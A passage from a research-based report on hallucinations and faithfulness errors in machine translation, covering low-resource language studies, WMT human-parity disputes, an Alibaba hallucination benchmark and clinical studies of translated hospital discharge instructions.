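Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English, at 6.2 percent for the small M2M-100 model and 3.2 percent for the large one. Into English, the rate was 1.8 percent for the small model and 2.3 percent for the medium one, and the published averages imply about 2.5 percent for the large one. The large model therefore hallucinated less than the small one only when translating out of English. The source text also contributed less to the output in translations out of English, which fits the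 idea that a decoder trained on little text in a language depends more on memorized text.

Hallucination could be even more common in directions without English, because the training data included few or no examples of some of them. The medium model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu. Medical text caused no general increase. In low-resource directions, the large model's rate was 0.6 percent on COVID-19 material and 1.0 percent on Wikipedia sentences in the same languages. In Wang and Sennrich's experiments, by contrast, unfamiliar subjects caused about a third of translations to fail. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a model trained on billions of web sentences has already encountered most subjects.

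All these rates are for extreme failures. If a system added "because he is ill" to an otherwise correct sentence, neither detector would be likely to flag it. The test for detached output could also miss some translations that are unrelated to the source, since Xu and colleagues found that a hallucinating network can still depend heavily on a few source words.

### Toxic output from the training data

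Guerreiro and colleagues checked the hallucinations against lists of toxic words and found matches almost only in low-resource languages, mainly in translations from English. More than one in eight of the Tamil hallucinations contained toxic text.

The same toxic sentences appeared for many different source sentences and in models of different sizes. When the researchers searched the web collections behind the training data, they found translations that matched the toxic output exactly. This is better evidence of memorization than the resemblance to Bible verses noted in 2018, because the researchers could look at the training text. SMaLL100 had also copied toxic hallucinations from the model it was trained to imitate.

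### A larger model or a different one

Making the M2M-100 model 29 times larger reduced its average hallucination rate in low-resource directions by about a quarter, from 15.2 to 11.2 percent. SMaLL100, which is smaller than any M2M-100 model, had a rate of 2.4 percent. Its training set had at most 100,000 sentence pairs per direction, so languages with more data did not dominate. Its decoder has 3 layers instead of 12, and its encoder receives the marker for the target language. The researchers suspect that the simpler decoder has to rely more on the source. Because all three features changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them mattered.

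Models that hallucinated less did not always translate better. From English to Welsh, SMaLL100 scored 46.4 on COMET and the large M2M-100 model scored 71.2. From English to Tamil, SMaLL100 scored higher, at 62.1 to the large model's 50.1.

Larger model size helped more in a separate test on news. For Hausa, a major West African language, the average rate for translation to and from English fell from 47.6 percent with the small model to 9.4 percent with the large one. SMaLL100's rate was even lower, at 5.7 percent.

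Guerreiro and colleagues then tried fallback systems, which retranslated a sentence whenever the first system hallucinated. Other models from the M2M-100 family often corrected oscillations but had more trouble with detached output, probably because they shared training data with the first system. Two systems from outside that family worked better, the 3.3-billion-parameter version of Meta's NLLB-200 and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5. Both clearly raised the COMET scores of the affected translations in low-resource languages. NLLB-200 usually raised them more, and ChatGPT produced almost no oscillations.

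A different model therefore helped more than a larger one of the same kind. But COMET scores do not show how many of the replacement translations were still unrelated to the source. A fallback also depends on detecting the first failure. Detectors that measure the source's contribution to the translation need access to the network's internal values, so Guerreiro and colleagues could not run theirs on ChatGPT.

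Developers still train small models on the output of large multilingual ones, because the large ones need too much computing power for a phone or laptop. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained 65-million-parameter models on translations by two versions of NLLB-200. The languages included Swahili, Igbo and Bambara, which is spoken in Mali.

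The usual method gives the small model one translation of each sentence, so the small model may learn an invented sentence as the only correct answer. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues supplied several translations of each sentence, which improved the small models overall. This should help when most of the large model's attempts are good, but less when the large model handles the language badly. The smaller of the two NLLB-200 models scored 59.2 from English to Swahili but only 30.9 from English to Bambara on chrF++, which measures overlap in words and characters with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

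### Dinka, Kanuri and Fulfulde in 2026

In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages and dialects. They ran Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 in May and June 2026. The Gemini and Claude models are small and inexpensive, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning to save time and money, so the results probably understate what the best language models can do.

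The worst results were for Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. Google scored 33.6 on chrF++ and Gemini 30.7 when translating from Dinka to English, compared with 60.2 and 58.9 from Hausa to English. Bansal and colleagues read some of the language models' English output and found that hallucinations were prevalent in both Dinka and Kanuri. In many cases, a model had invented translations for all the sentences from conversations between doctors and patients. The table includes an example from Nigerian Fulfulde, where errors were less severe but still common.

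| Source language and system | Meaning of the source | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Kanuri, GPT-5.4 | Extended surveillance would need an end date | People have ten fingers and ten toes |
| Nigerian Fulfulde, GPT-4o | "since you have a fever" | "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." |
| Dinka, Gemini | The World Health Organization does not recommend coveralls | The organization has not yet approved masks against COVID-19 |
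| Kanuri, Gemini | Turkey seized ventilators meant for Spain | Turkey is sending ventilators to Spain |

A patient or doctor would probably question the mentions of fingers and the prayer mat. The statements about masks and ventilators are more dangerous because they fit the subject and sound like news. Many of the invented statements were religious, as in 2018, but the study does not trace them to any training text.

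In a study by Bansal and colleagues, four people compared 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with the English originals. Each put between 38 and 60 percent of the translations in the worst category, which includes hallucinations, misleading mistranslations and incomprehensible text. For Hindi, none of the four put more than 2.4 percent in that category. The study doesn't give a separate rate for hallucinations.

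Some systems declined to translate. Claude gave no translation for 62 percent of the Dinka sentences and usually explained that it did not know the language well enough. Gemini returned nothing for 79 percent of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri. GPT-4o refused about a quarter of the translations into Dinka, but the newer GPT-5.4 attempted them. A refusal is inconvenient, but unlike a fluent invented translation, it makes clear to a health worker that an interpreter is needed.

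OpenAI's content filters also blocked 28 percent of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka. The researchers could not tell whether the filters had misjudged harmless sentences or the model had produced hateful ones. Without the blocked sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 26.9 on chrF++, still below Google and Gemini.

### Sylheti and the problem of definitions

In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) tested five language models on translation between standard Bangla and Sylheti, a related variety with about 11 million speakers. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction and found hallucinations in roughly 15 to 17 percent of translations made with ordinary prompts. The rate fell to between 12.6 and 13.8 percent when the prompt included grammar rules, a dictionary and an instruction to check that the result was authentic.

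The improvement was small, and the test was somewhat biased in the method's favor because part of the dictionary came from the same collection as the test sentences. Still, all five models improved, and the method is an easy remedy for languages that have a dictionary but few translated texts.

The Sylheti rates look much like those of the M2M-100 models, but the studies counted different things.

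| Study | What counts | Who or what decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Output detached from the source, or repeated phrases | Programs that flag only clear cases | 2.4% to 15.2% in low-resource directions with English |
| Prama and colleagues | Any "hallucinated or semantically inconsistent" content | Human annotators | 12.6% to 17% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Unrelated output, or invented additions to a correct translation | The researchers' reading of examples | No rate |

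A single wrong detail could make a Sylheti translation count as a hallucination, but the programs in the M2M-100 study would not flag it, so the Sylheti rate would probably be much lower under that study's definition. Prama and colleagues also describe a milder problem that can overlap with hallucination. The models often replaced Sylheti words, such as those for "girl" and "father", with forms closer to standard Bangla. These replacements keep the meaning but aren't Sylheti.

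### Whether newer systems solved the problem

None of these studies compares old and new systems on the same languages with the same definition of hallucination, but the overall scores suggest that the problem has moved to smaller languages. Tamil and Hausa were among the languages that M2M-100 handled badly. In 2026, Bansal and colleagues found at least one system that translated Tamil into English well enough to use in a crisis, and Google's score was far higher from Hausa than from Dinka. Good average scores do not rule out occasional inventions, but a system that failed in every second or third sentence would be unlikely to achieve them.

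Oscillations show a similar shift. ChatGPT hardly ever produced them in the languages tested in 2023, but GPT-4o and Claude both repeated meaningless strings when translating into Nigerian Fulfulde.

Progress has been uneven even for languages with established support. Google's chrF++ score for Somali-to-English translation fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then rose to 59.4 in 2026.

Developers have also kept adding languages. In 2023 neither Google nor Microsoft offered Dinka, Kanuri or Fulfulde. By 2025 Google supported all three. Its score for translating Dinka into English was 33.8 that year and 33.6 in 2026.

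## Whether faithfulness errors shrank as systems grew

Since 2018, researchers have argued about whether machines translate as well as people do for languages with plentiful training data, such as Chinese, German and Russian. The overall scores they cite can hide changes in faithfulness. Suppose an old system makes 20 fluency errors and 10 accuracy errors per thousand words, and a new one makes 2 and 4. Accuracy errors have fallen by 60 percent, but their share of all errors has doubled, from a third to two-thirds. The worst errors, such as a dropped *nicht* ("not") or an invented sentence, could also decline more slowly than errors overall. The number of errors, the share that are accuracy errors and the frequency of the worst errors therefore need separate evidence.

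### Microsoft's claim of parity

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's latest neural system had matched professional translators on the news test from the 2017 WMT competition. Bilingual crowd workers scored each English sentence against its Chinese source. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, and found none. Under this definition, a weak evaluation makes parity easier to reach, because a small sample or careless raters can hide a real difference.

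Other companies made similar claims. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a reply to Microsoft by Toral and colleagues, reports that the translation company SDL said it had "cracked" Russian-to-English translation with "near perfect" results. Toral and colleagues separated the test sentences first written in Chinese from those translated into Chinese. On the original Chinese sentences, they found evidence that Microsoft's system had not reached human parity. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human from machine translations.

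In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare the human and machine translations, either as single sentences or as whole articles. On adequacy, the translators had no clear preference when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Some errors are invisible in a single sentence. Chinese often omits the subject, for example, so a system might write "he denied the report" when the previous sentence shows that a company denied it. On fluency, the translators preferred the human version in both conditions, so the machine's weaknesses were not limited to faithfulness.

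A follow-up, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), attributed Microsoft's result to the choice of raters, the missing context and how the reference translations were made. It also noted that the studies supporting the use of crowd workers had tested older, weaker systems. The 2019 WMT competition led to further claims of parity and even "super-human" performance. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* rejected most of them on similar grounds.

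### Re-scoring by professional translators

These disputes left open how far the official rankings could be trusted. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators use MQM to mark errors in English-to-German and Chinese-to-English output from top systems in the 2020 WMT competition. The translators could see the whole document.

The professionals' ranking of the systems differed substantially from that of WMT's crowd workers, and they clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Mistranslation was the most common error in the machine output and accounted for most of its gap to the human translations. By 2020, then, the best systems' main problem was accuracy, but they changed the meaning of words and phrases more often than they dropped content.

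### The 2025 WMT competition

The competition's human evaluation first included language models in 2023, and in 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in most language pairs. In 2025, all but one of the outside teams used a language model. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe that year's evaluation in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. It met two of the main objections from 2018, because annotators saw whole documents and every source text was originally written in the source language.

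For most language pairs, annotators used Error Span Annotation (ESA), marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the segment, usually a paragraph, from 0 to 100. Unlike MQM, ESA does not record whether an error concerns accuracy or fluency. The table compares the human translation with that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall.

| | Human translation | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
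| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |

Gemini matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The human translations came from several agencies, and Kocmi and colleagues note that they may not have been checked as thoroughly as sworn or published translations. The low score for the Russian human translation suggests that some were mediocre.

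The results also varied with the kind of annotator. Professional translators, joined by linguists for Chinese and Japanese, annotated six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation finished in the top group in five of them. Selected crowd workers or people from a Czech university, including students, annotated the other nine, and the human translation finished in the top group only for Egyptian Arabic. This fits the 2018 finding that professionals are better at telling human and machine translations apart. But the pairs also differed in language and in the quality of the human translation, so the annotators may not explain the difference.

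For Serbian, the organisers had a researcher with translation experience annotate 40 documents again. The official annotators had missed obviously wrong words and marked correct passages as errors. They had marked 19.2 percent of the words in the human translation, while the researcher marked 7.8 percent, and 5.8 percent in Gemini's translation. The researcher considered slightly more of the human translation exceptionally idiomatic, 4.2 percent of words against 3.6. Gemini therefore kept its lead in Serbian under a more careful check, though only one person did the checking.

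Professional translators scored translations in two language pairs with MQM, and the human translation scored better in both. From Japanese to Chinese, it lost 3.5 points per segment and Gemini lost 4.4. A major error usually loses five points, so Gemini made the equivalent of about one extra major error in every five or six segments. From English to Korean, the human translation lost 1.9 points and Gemini lost 2.7, but the difference was not statistically significant.

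A low ESA score can reflect problems other than unfaithfulness, such as the wrong language variety or script. Gemini scored 60.6 for Egyptian Arabic, compared with 78.5 for the human translation, but systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety. Some Serbian annotators marked every word as wrong because a system had used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic.

### The 2026 WMT competition

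Some of the rules that WMT (2026) published for the next competition also affect what counts as an error. Each text came with instructions, such as to use a formal tone or certain terms, and ignoring them counted as a translation error. Annotators judged translations of spoken material against the original video, but the systems also received an automatic transcript that contained mistakes. A system that accurately translated those mistakes would therefore appear unfaithful.

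*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the published annotations for 16 language pairs. Human translations made from scratch had the highest average score of any entry. Human post-editing, in which a translator corrects machine output, came eighth when scores were averaged over segments and second when they were averaged over documents. The choice of averaging method matters because annotators scored each spoken document as one item but divided some software documents into as many as 37.

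Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were among the strongest machine entries. On one set of 4,912 segments, Gemini averaged 82.8 and GPT-5.5 about 80.5. Human translation from scratch averaged 83.7 on a different, smaller set. Only six of the 16 language pairs had any human translation, so these averages cannot show how large the gap is or whether it exists in every language. Gemini did much better on text alone (88.6) than on documents with video or screenshots (74.7).

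*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked post-edited translations far above translations from scratch, with average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3. One explanation it suggests is that such a judge penalizes a human translator's freer choices but not translations that stay close to the structure of the source. The human annotators' results support that explanation, since they put translation from scratch first. Claims of parity based on a language model's scores therefore need particular caution.

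### The Alibaba hallucination benchmark

The press has reported much higher error rates. Voss (2026) wrote in the news article *AI Translation Hallucination Hits 60%, Risks Patients* that language models "hallucinate in translation at rates between 33% and nearly 60%", citing a 2025 study by Alibaba of 17 models and 11 language pairs. Voss does not explain how the researchers chose the test sentences.

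In the original paper, *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues had four models translate about 4 million English sentences, mostly from web text, into languages such as Chinese, Portuguese and Arabic. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Alibaba's own Qwen3-Max. Three other language models then checked the 16 million translations, and professional linguists reviewed those in which at least two of the three detected a hallucination. The final test set contains 5,435 confirmed hallucinations.

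The researchers then had 17 models translate the source texts of those 5,435 cases. Most of the models hallucinated on between 33 percent (GPT-4o-mini, the lowest rate) and 58 percent of the texts, and one small model, Seed-X-PPO-7B, did so on 84 percent. The texts were chosen because each had already caused at least one model to hallucinate, so these rates don't measure how often the models hallucinate on ordinary text. Some of the tested models had also produced the original failures, so their rates depend partly on how many of those failures were their own.

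The large collection better shows how often hallucinations occur in ordinary text. Its 5,435 cases are about one in every 3,000 translations. The true rate is probably higher, because the linguists checked only what the automatic judges had flagged. When Wu and colleagues grouped the whole collection by length, the hallucination rate was highest for texts of fewer than 50 characters, at about 0.24 percent. It was lowest between 100 and 499 characters, then rose again for longer texts.

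The team also counted untranslated text and output in the wrong language as hallucinations. Most readers would notice output in the wrong language, which made up 69 percent of GPT-4o-mini's hallucinations and 67 percent of Gemini's. Invented content made up 69 percent of Qwen3-Max's. In one example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence about buying the box on Tmall, an online shop owned by Alibaba, a detail a Chinese reader would have no reason to doubt.

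Omissions and ordinary mistranslations do not count. Translating *er geht ja nicht nach hause* as "he goes home", which drops the negation, would not be counted, so even the rate for the large collection does not estimate how often models change the meaning.

### Errors in general and the worst errors

Errors per thousand words have probably fallen. According to Voss, a 2026 report by Intento found a median of 31 severity-weighted errors per thousand words for language models and 58 for older translation engines. The report compares two kinds of system at one time, and Intento has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells translation software.

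WMT results cannot show a trend over the years, because the organisers keep making the test harder. In 2025 they used a program to predict which news, social media and spoken texts would be hardest to translate, and kept those. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a commercial translation model, describes an older test set, WMT24++, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 set as much harder. Even on the difficult 2025 texts, annotators found an average of only 0.2 major errors per segment of roughly 100 words from English to Japanese, and 0.9 from English to Russian. These averages include many systems weaker than Gemini. However, the annotators often disagreed, and their scores correlated at only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.36 for Russian.

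The evidence on what share of errors concern accuracy is older. In 2017, Castilho and colleagues found that this share was somewhat larger in neural than in phrase-based output, and in 2020 mistranslation was the main problem. Since 2024, WMT has mostly used Error Span Annotation (ESA), and Kanojia and colleagues found that none of the 561,481 errors marked in the 2026 competition had a category. About 13 percent of the marks show where something should be inserted, which could be a clause or just a comma. This suggests that omissions are a minority of the errors systems still make, but the marks don't show how many of the others concern accuracy. *North Small Translate* describes using GPT-5.6 Sol to judge adequacy and fluency separately, which could provide this information if such judges prove reliable.

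Serious errors seem to have been harder to eliminate than minor ones. Kanojia and colleagues entered the 2026 competition with translations that a program had selected from the output of seven models. They report the average number of errors per segment for this entry and for the two kinds of human translation.

| | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Selected machine translations | 1.58 | 0.55 |
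| Human translation from scratch | 1.22 | 0.30 |
| Human post-editing | 0.81 | 0.36 |

The machine translations had about 30 percent more errors than human translations from scratch, but over 80 percent more major errors. About a third of the machine translations came from smaller open models, which did much worse than GPT-5.5 and Gemini, so the best models alone would probably come closer to the human results. Post-editing left the fewest errors overall but slightly more major ones than translation from scratch. This would fit with translators polishing fluent machine output but missing some of its changes of meaning, though without error categories nobody can confirm that the major errors were changes of meaning.

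The available counts do not show a clear fall in completely invented translations. Guerreiro and colleagues confirmed hallucinations in about 0.02 percent of 1.3 million German-to-English translations in 2022, and the Alibaba team in about 0.03 percent of 16 million translations in 2025. The Alibaba count covers more languages, includes wrong-language output and comes from web text that may be messier, so the slightly higher figure is not evidence that hallucinations became more common. The Alibaba team also reports that leading language models have hallucination rates near zero on earlier test sets, including the one from 2022. But researchers built those sets around the failures of older networks, and a new model can translate every sentence in them correctly and still fail on others.

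## Accuracy studies of translated medical instructions

An error count is a poor guide to what happens to someone who acts on a translation. Doctors have tried to find out by studying translated discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from a hospital about their diagnosis, their medicines and the symptoms that should bring them back. In most of the studies, researchers run instructions through a translation program. Bilingual translators, clinicians or volunteers then judge whether the translation kept the meaning, or score its adequacy, fluency, meaning and severity from 1 to 5. A low severity score means that an error could hurt the patient.

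Some researchers use standard instructions that a hospital has edited for general use. Others use what doctors typed for particular patients, including abbreviations and spelling mistakes. These patient-specific instructions are harder to translate and closer to what patients receive.

### Google Translate before and after the neural system

Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies of Nottingham Children's Hospital in England tested Google Translate in 2014, when it was still a statistical system. They had it translate ten phrases into 26 languages, according to Scientific American's *When Patient and Doc Speak Different Languages, Google Translate Can Help--or Hinder*. By their own measure, it was 74 percent accurate for western European languages, 46 percent for Asian ones and 45 percent for African ones. "Your wife is stable" often came out as "your wife cannot fall over", which most listeners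 would recognize as an error. Patil and Davies acknowledged that they had not tested human translators, who also make mistakes.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known test of the neural system in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*. They used 100 sets of instructions, containing 647 sentences, that emergency doctors had typed for patients, and deliberately included many with medication changes. Translators translated Google's Spanish and Chinese back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each sentence had kept its content and how much harm an error could do, and a third settled disagreements.

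Google Translate translated 92 percent of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81 percent into Chinese. The clinicians saw potential for significant harm in 2 percent of the Spanish sentences and 8 percent of the Chinese ones. For sentences about medication, the figures were 6 percent in Spanish and 16 percent in Chinese. An earlier study that Khoong and colleagues cite found that Google Translate's Spanish was only 60 percent accurate on patient education material, with serious errors in 4 percent.

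One doctor wrote "Hold the kidney medicine", meaning that the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. The Chinese version, translated back, was "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor". The Spanish version also told the patient to keep the medicine. The clinicians rated both errors as life-threatening, and a patient would have no reason to doubt either sentence. But both translations used the wrong sense of "hold", and in the Dutch comparison SYSTRAN's rule-based system made this kind of error about five times as often as Google's neural one.

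Some of the other errors came from mistakes in the doctor's English. Sentences with a spelling or grammar mistake had 2.6 times the odds of an inaccurate translation in both languages. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain". An English reader would have guessed the right word, but the patient would have read about a spot on the back.

These rates are per sentence, but patients receive whole sets of instructions, which averaged about six and a half sentences each. If harmful errors were scattered at random, about 14 percent of the Spanish sets and 41 percent of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster in badly written sets, so the true shares are likely lower.

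Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) widened the range of languages to seven in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*. They used Google Translate to translate 20 common instructions. Between March 2019 and February 2020, 20 bilingual volunteers who did not work in health care explained aloud in English what each translation meant, and the researchers recorded whether the intended meaning had been preserved. It was preserved in 94 percent of ratings for Spanish, 90 percent for Tagalog, 82.5 percent for Korean, 81.7 percent for Chinese, 77.5 percent for Vietnamese, 67.5 percent for Farsi and 55 percent for Armenian.

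In Armenian, advice to take over-the-counter ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, a warning to stop taking the blood thinner Coumadin became a warning to stop taking soybean. The second error is more dangerous because a patient could follow that advice and keep taking the drug. Taira and colleagues reported average severity scores ranging from 3.4 for Armenian to 4.8 for Spanish, but not the share of translations that could cause harm.

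### Comparisons with professional translators

Judging whether an error rate of 8 percent is unusual requires a human comparison, which Ryan Brewster and colleagues provided in 2024. They compared ChatGPT, Google Translate and professional services on translating 20 standard pediatric instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics. Both programs came close to the professionals in Spanish and Portuguese, but in Haitian Creole, potentially significant errors appeared in 33.3 percent of ChatGPT's translations, 23.3 percent of Google's and 8.3 percent of the professionals' (Medical Xpress, 2024).

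The most thorough comparison comes from Seattle Children's Hospital. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 real sets of instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored a machine translation and a human translation of each section without being told which was which. The machine translations came from Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a neural system built for translation. The hospital had also considered a language model, but its informatics leaders feared hallucinations, and its language staff preferred the Microsoft system in a small trial.

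An error counted as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient, impair care or delay it. In Spanish, 7 percent of the machine-translated sections contained such an error, as did 7 percent of the professionally translated ones. In Somali, the figures were 92 percent for machine translation and 13 percent for professional translation, and Chinese and Vietnamese fell in between.

One in five of the Chinese sections translated by professionals had an impactful error, as did 20 of their 34 complete sets. Either the scale was strict or the professional translations that hospitals buy are less reliable than people assume. A strict scale would also raise the machine's error rates, so the gap between the professional and machine rates is more informative than either rate alone.

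The scores also do not fit the old warning about fluency well. The machine translations fell further below the professional ones on fluency than on adequacy in Spanish (0.38 against 0.08 points), Chinese (0.89 against 0.49) and Vietnamese (0.70 against 0.54). Somali was the exception, with a slightly larger gap in adequacy (1.86 against 1.71), but the machine averaged 2.1 out of 5 for fluency there, so a family would probably see that something was wrong. Individual fluent errors can still occur without being visible in the averages. One translation in the study kept the line "I do not feel good" and omitted the next, which told the patient to take rescue medication.

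In a follow-up study, *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared professional translations with those of a newer model, ChatGPT-4o, and with ChatGPT-4o drafts corrected by a professional. They used 20 real pediatric instructions, translated into six languages. The 42 raters included linguists, clinicians and, unusually, family caregivers. For overall quality in Armenian, ChatGPT-4o averaged 2.4 out of 5, the professionals 3.6 and the corrected drafts 3.9. ChatGPT-4o also did badly in Somali, but in Bengali and Spanish its scores were close to the professionals'.

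Correcting a draft took 7.1 minutes on average, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. The linguist spent only 3.9 minutes on each Somali draft and 11.2 on each Armenian one, although both started from poor output. Raters gave the corrected Somali lower scores for adequacy and fluency than the professional translation. This may be because the editing was too light, but Brewster and colleagues did not test this.

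### Language models on emergency instructions

Some of the researchers behind the 2019 study repeated it with a language model. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency instructions translated into Spanish, Chinese and Russian. Both programs translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese, and did less well in Russian. ChatGPT-4 was generally more accurate, especially in Chinese and Russian. Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6 percent or less.

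The best result so far is for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to translate 100 real sets of instructions from a Boston emergency department, after refining the prompt on other sets from the same department. Two physicians and two medical interpreters gave average scores between 4.8 and 5.0. Only one translation received a score as low as 3, from a single reviewer who disliked *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion", and the team later judged the term acceptable. None of the 100 translations was unacceptable, but with a sample of that size the true rate of unacceptable translations could still be as high as about 3 percent.

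Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, tested the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on translation into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. A professional medical translator for each language found no harmful output from ChatGPT-4. In Albanian, Google translated the "dates" of a pregnancy as "appointments". The paper's breakdown by language lists three sets of instructions with harmful errors for Copilot and three for Google, which does not match its stated total. The study used only four source texts, so it is little more than a pilot.

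### Lost negations in Amharic and Tigrinya

In *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025) used Google Translate to translate 500 medical sentences into each of two languages of Ethiopia and Eritrea. Half the sentences came from World Health Organization material and half from hospital discharge summaries. Native speakers labelled the results, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the labels.

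Several of the failures described in earlier sections also occurred here, with clinical consequences. "Strict non-weight bearing" became "strict weight bearing", so a patient would read that they should stand on an injured leg. One translation omitted the word "amoxicillin" from an instruction to take 500 mg twice a day. In Tigrinya, Google consistently translated "antibiotics" as "insecticide". Most of the errors with high or life-threatening risk involved medical terms, and omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones.

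The raters found 46.6 percent of the discharge sentences and 38.5 percent of the general health sentences inadequately translated. These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Nigatu and colleagues selected sentences to get a good variety of errors. They translated sentences into each language and back, and deliberately included many that had changed in the process.

They also tested two remedies that did not change Google's system. One used a language model to rephrase the English first, and the other translated through Arabic, which is related to both languages. Both remedies produced more error-free translations and fewer life-threatening errors in the discharge sentences. But "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya, and the language model sometimes added details. For example, a "stump" became the patient's hand, although the English did not say which limb it was.

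### Which results can be compared

The table brings the studies together. Dates are for the translations where the researchers reported them, and otherwise for publication.

| Study | System and date | Languages | Unit rated | Accuracy | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and Davies | Google Translate, 2014 | 26 | 10 phrases per language | 45% to 74% by region | Not reported |
| Khoong and colleagues | Google Translate, published 2019 | Spanish, Chinese | 647 sentences | 92%, 81% | 2%, 8% |
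| Taira and colleagues | Google Translate, 2019–20 | Seven | 20 instructions, 2 to 5 readers per language | 55% (Armenian) to 94% (Spanish) | Average scores only |
| Brewster's 2024 study | ChatGPT, Google Translate, professionals, published 2024 | Haitian Creole | 20 standard instructions | Scores only | 33.3%, 23.3%, 8.3% |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate, published 2025 | Spanish, Chinese, Russian | Sentences | At least 90% in Spanish and Chinese, lower in Russian | At most 6% |
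| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator against professionals, published 2025 | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Somali | 148 sections | Scores only | Spanish 7% and 7%, Chinese 52% and 20%, Vietnamese 41% and 14%, Somali 92% and 13% |
| Brewster and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, December 2024 | Six | 20 instructions | Overall quality 2.4 of 5 (Armenian), 3.6 (Bengali) | Average scores only |
| Nigatu and colleagues | Google Translate, published 2025 | Amharic, Tigrinya | 500 selected sentences per language | 53.4% (discharge), 61.5% (general) | Over 17% of mistranslated discharge sentences high-risk |
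| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Copilot, Google Translate, September 2024 | Albanian, Portuguese, Vietnamese | 4 instructions | 3.8, 3.6 and 3.5 of 5 | 0, 3 and 3 of 12 translations |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, published 2026 | Spanish | 100 instructions | 4.9 of 5 | None |

Comparisons within a row are the safest, because the same raters judged the machine and the professionals on the same texts. Between rows, the sentence accuracy figures from the 2019 and 2025 studies, which share some researchers, are the most comparable. They suggest that the accuracy of Google's Chinese translations rose from 81 percent to at least 90, although the sentences differed. The 2019 and 2021 results for Spanish and Chinese also agree well, even though one study used professional translators and the other used volunteers.

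The harm rate for Chinese was 8 percent of sentences in 2019 and 52 percent of sections in the Seattle study, so the higher figure does not mean that translation got worse. If each section had four sentences, a rate of 8 percent per sentence would put a harmful error in about 28 percent of sections. The Seattle study also counted errors that would only delay care as harmful, which may explain much of the remaining difference.

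Average severity scores are not a substitute for harm rates either. Azure's Vietnamese translations averaged a seemingly tolerable 3.6 out of 5 for severity, yet 41 percent of their sections had an impactful error. The Armenian and Farsi translations in the 2021 study, which averaged 3.4 and 3.7, could have similarly high rates of such errors.

### The US rule on human review

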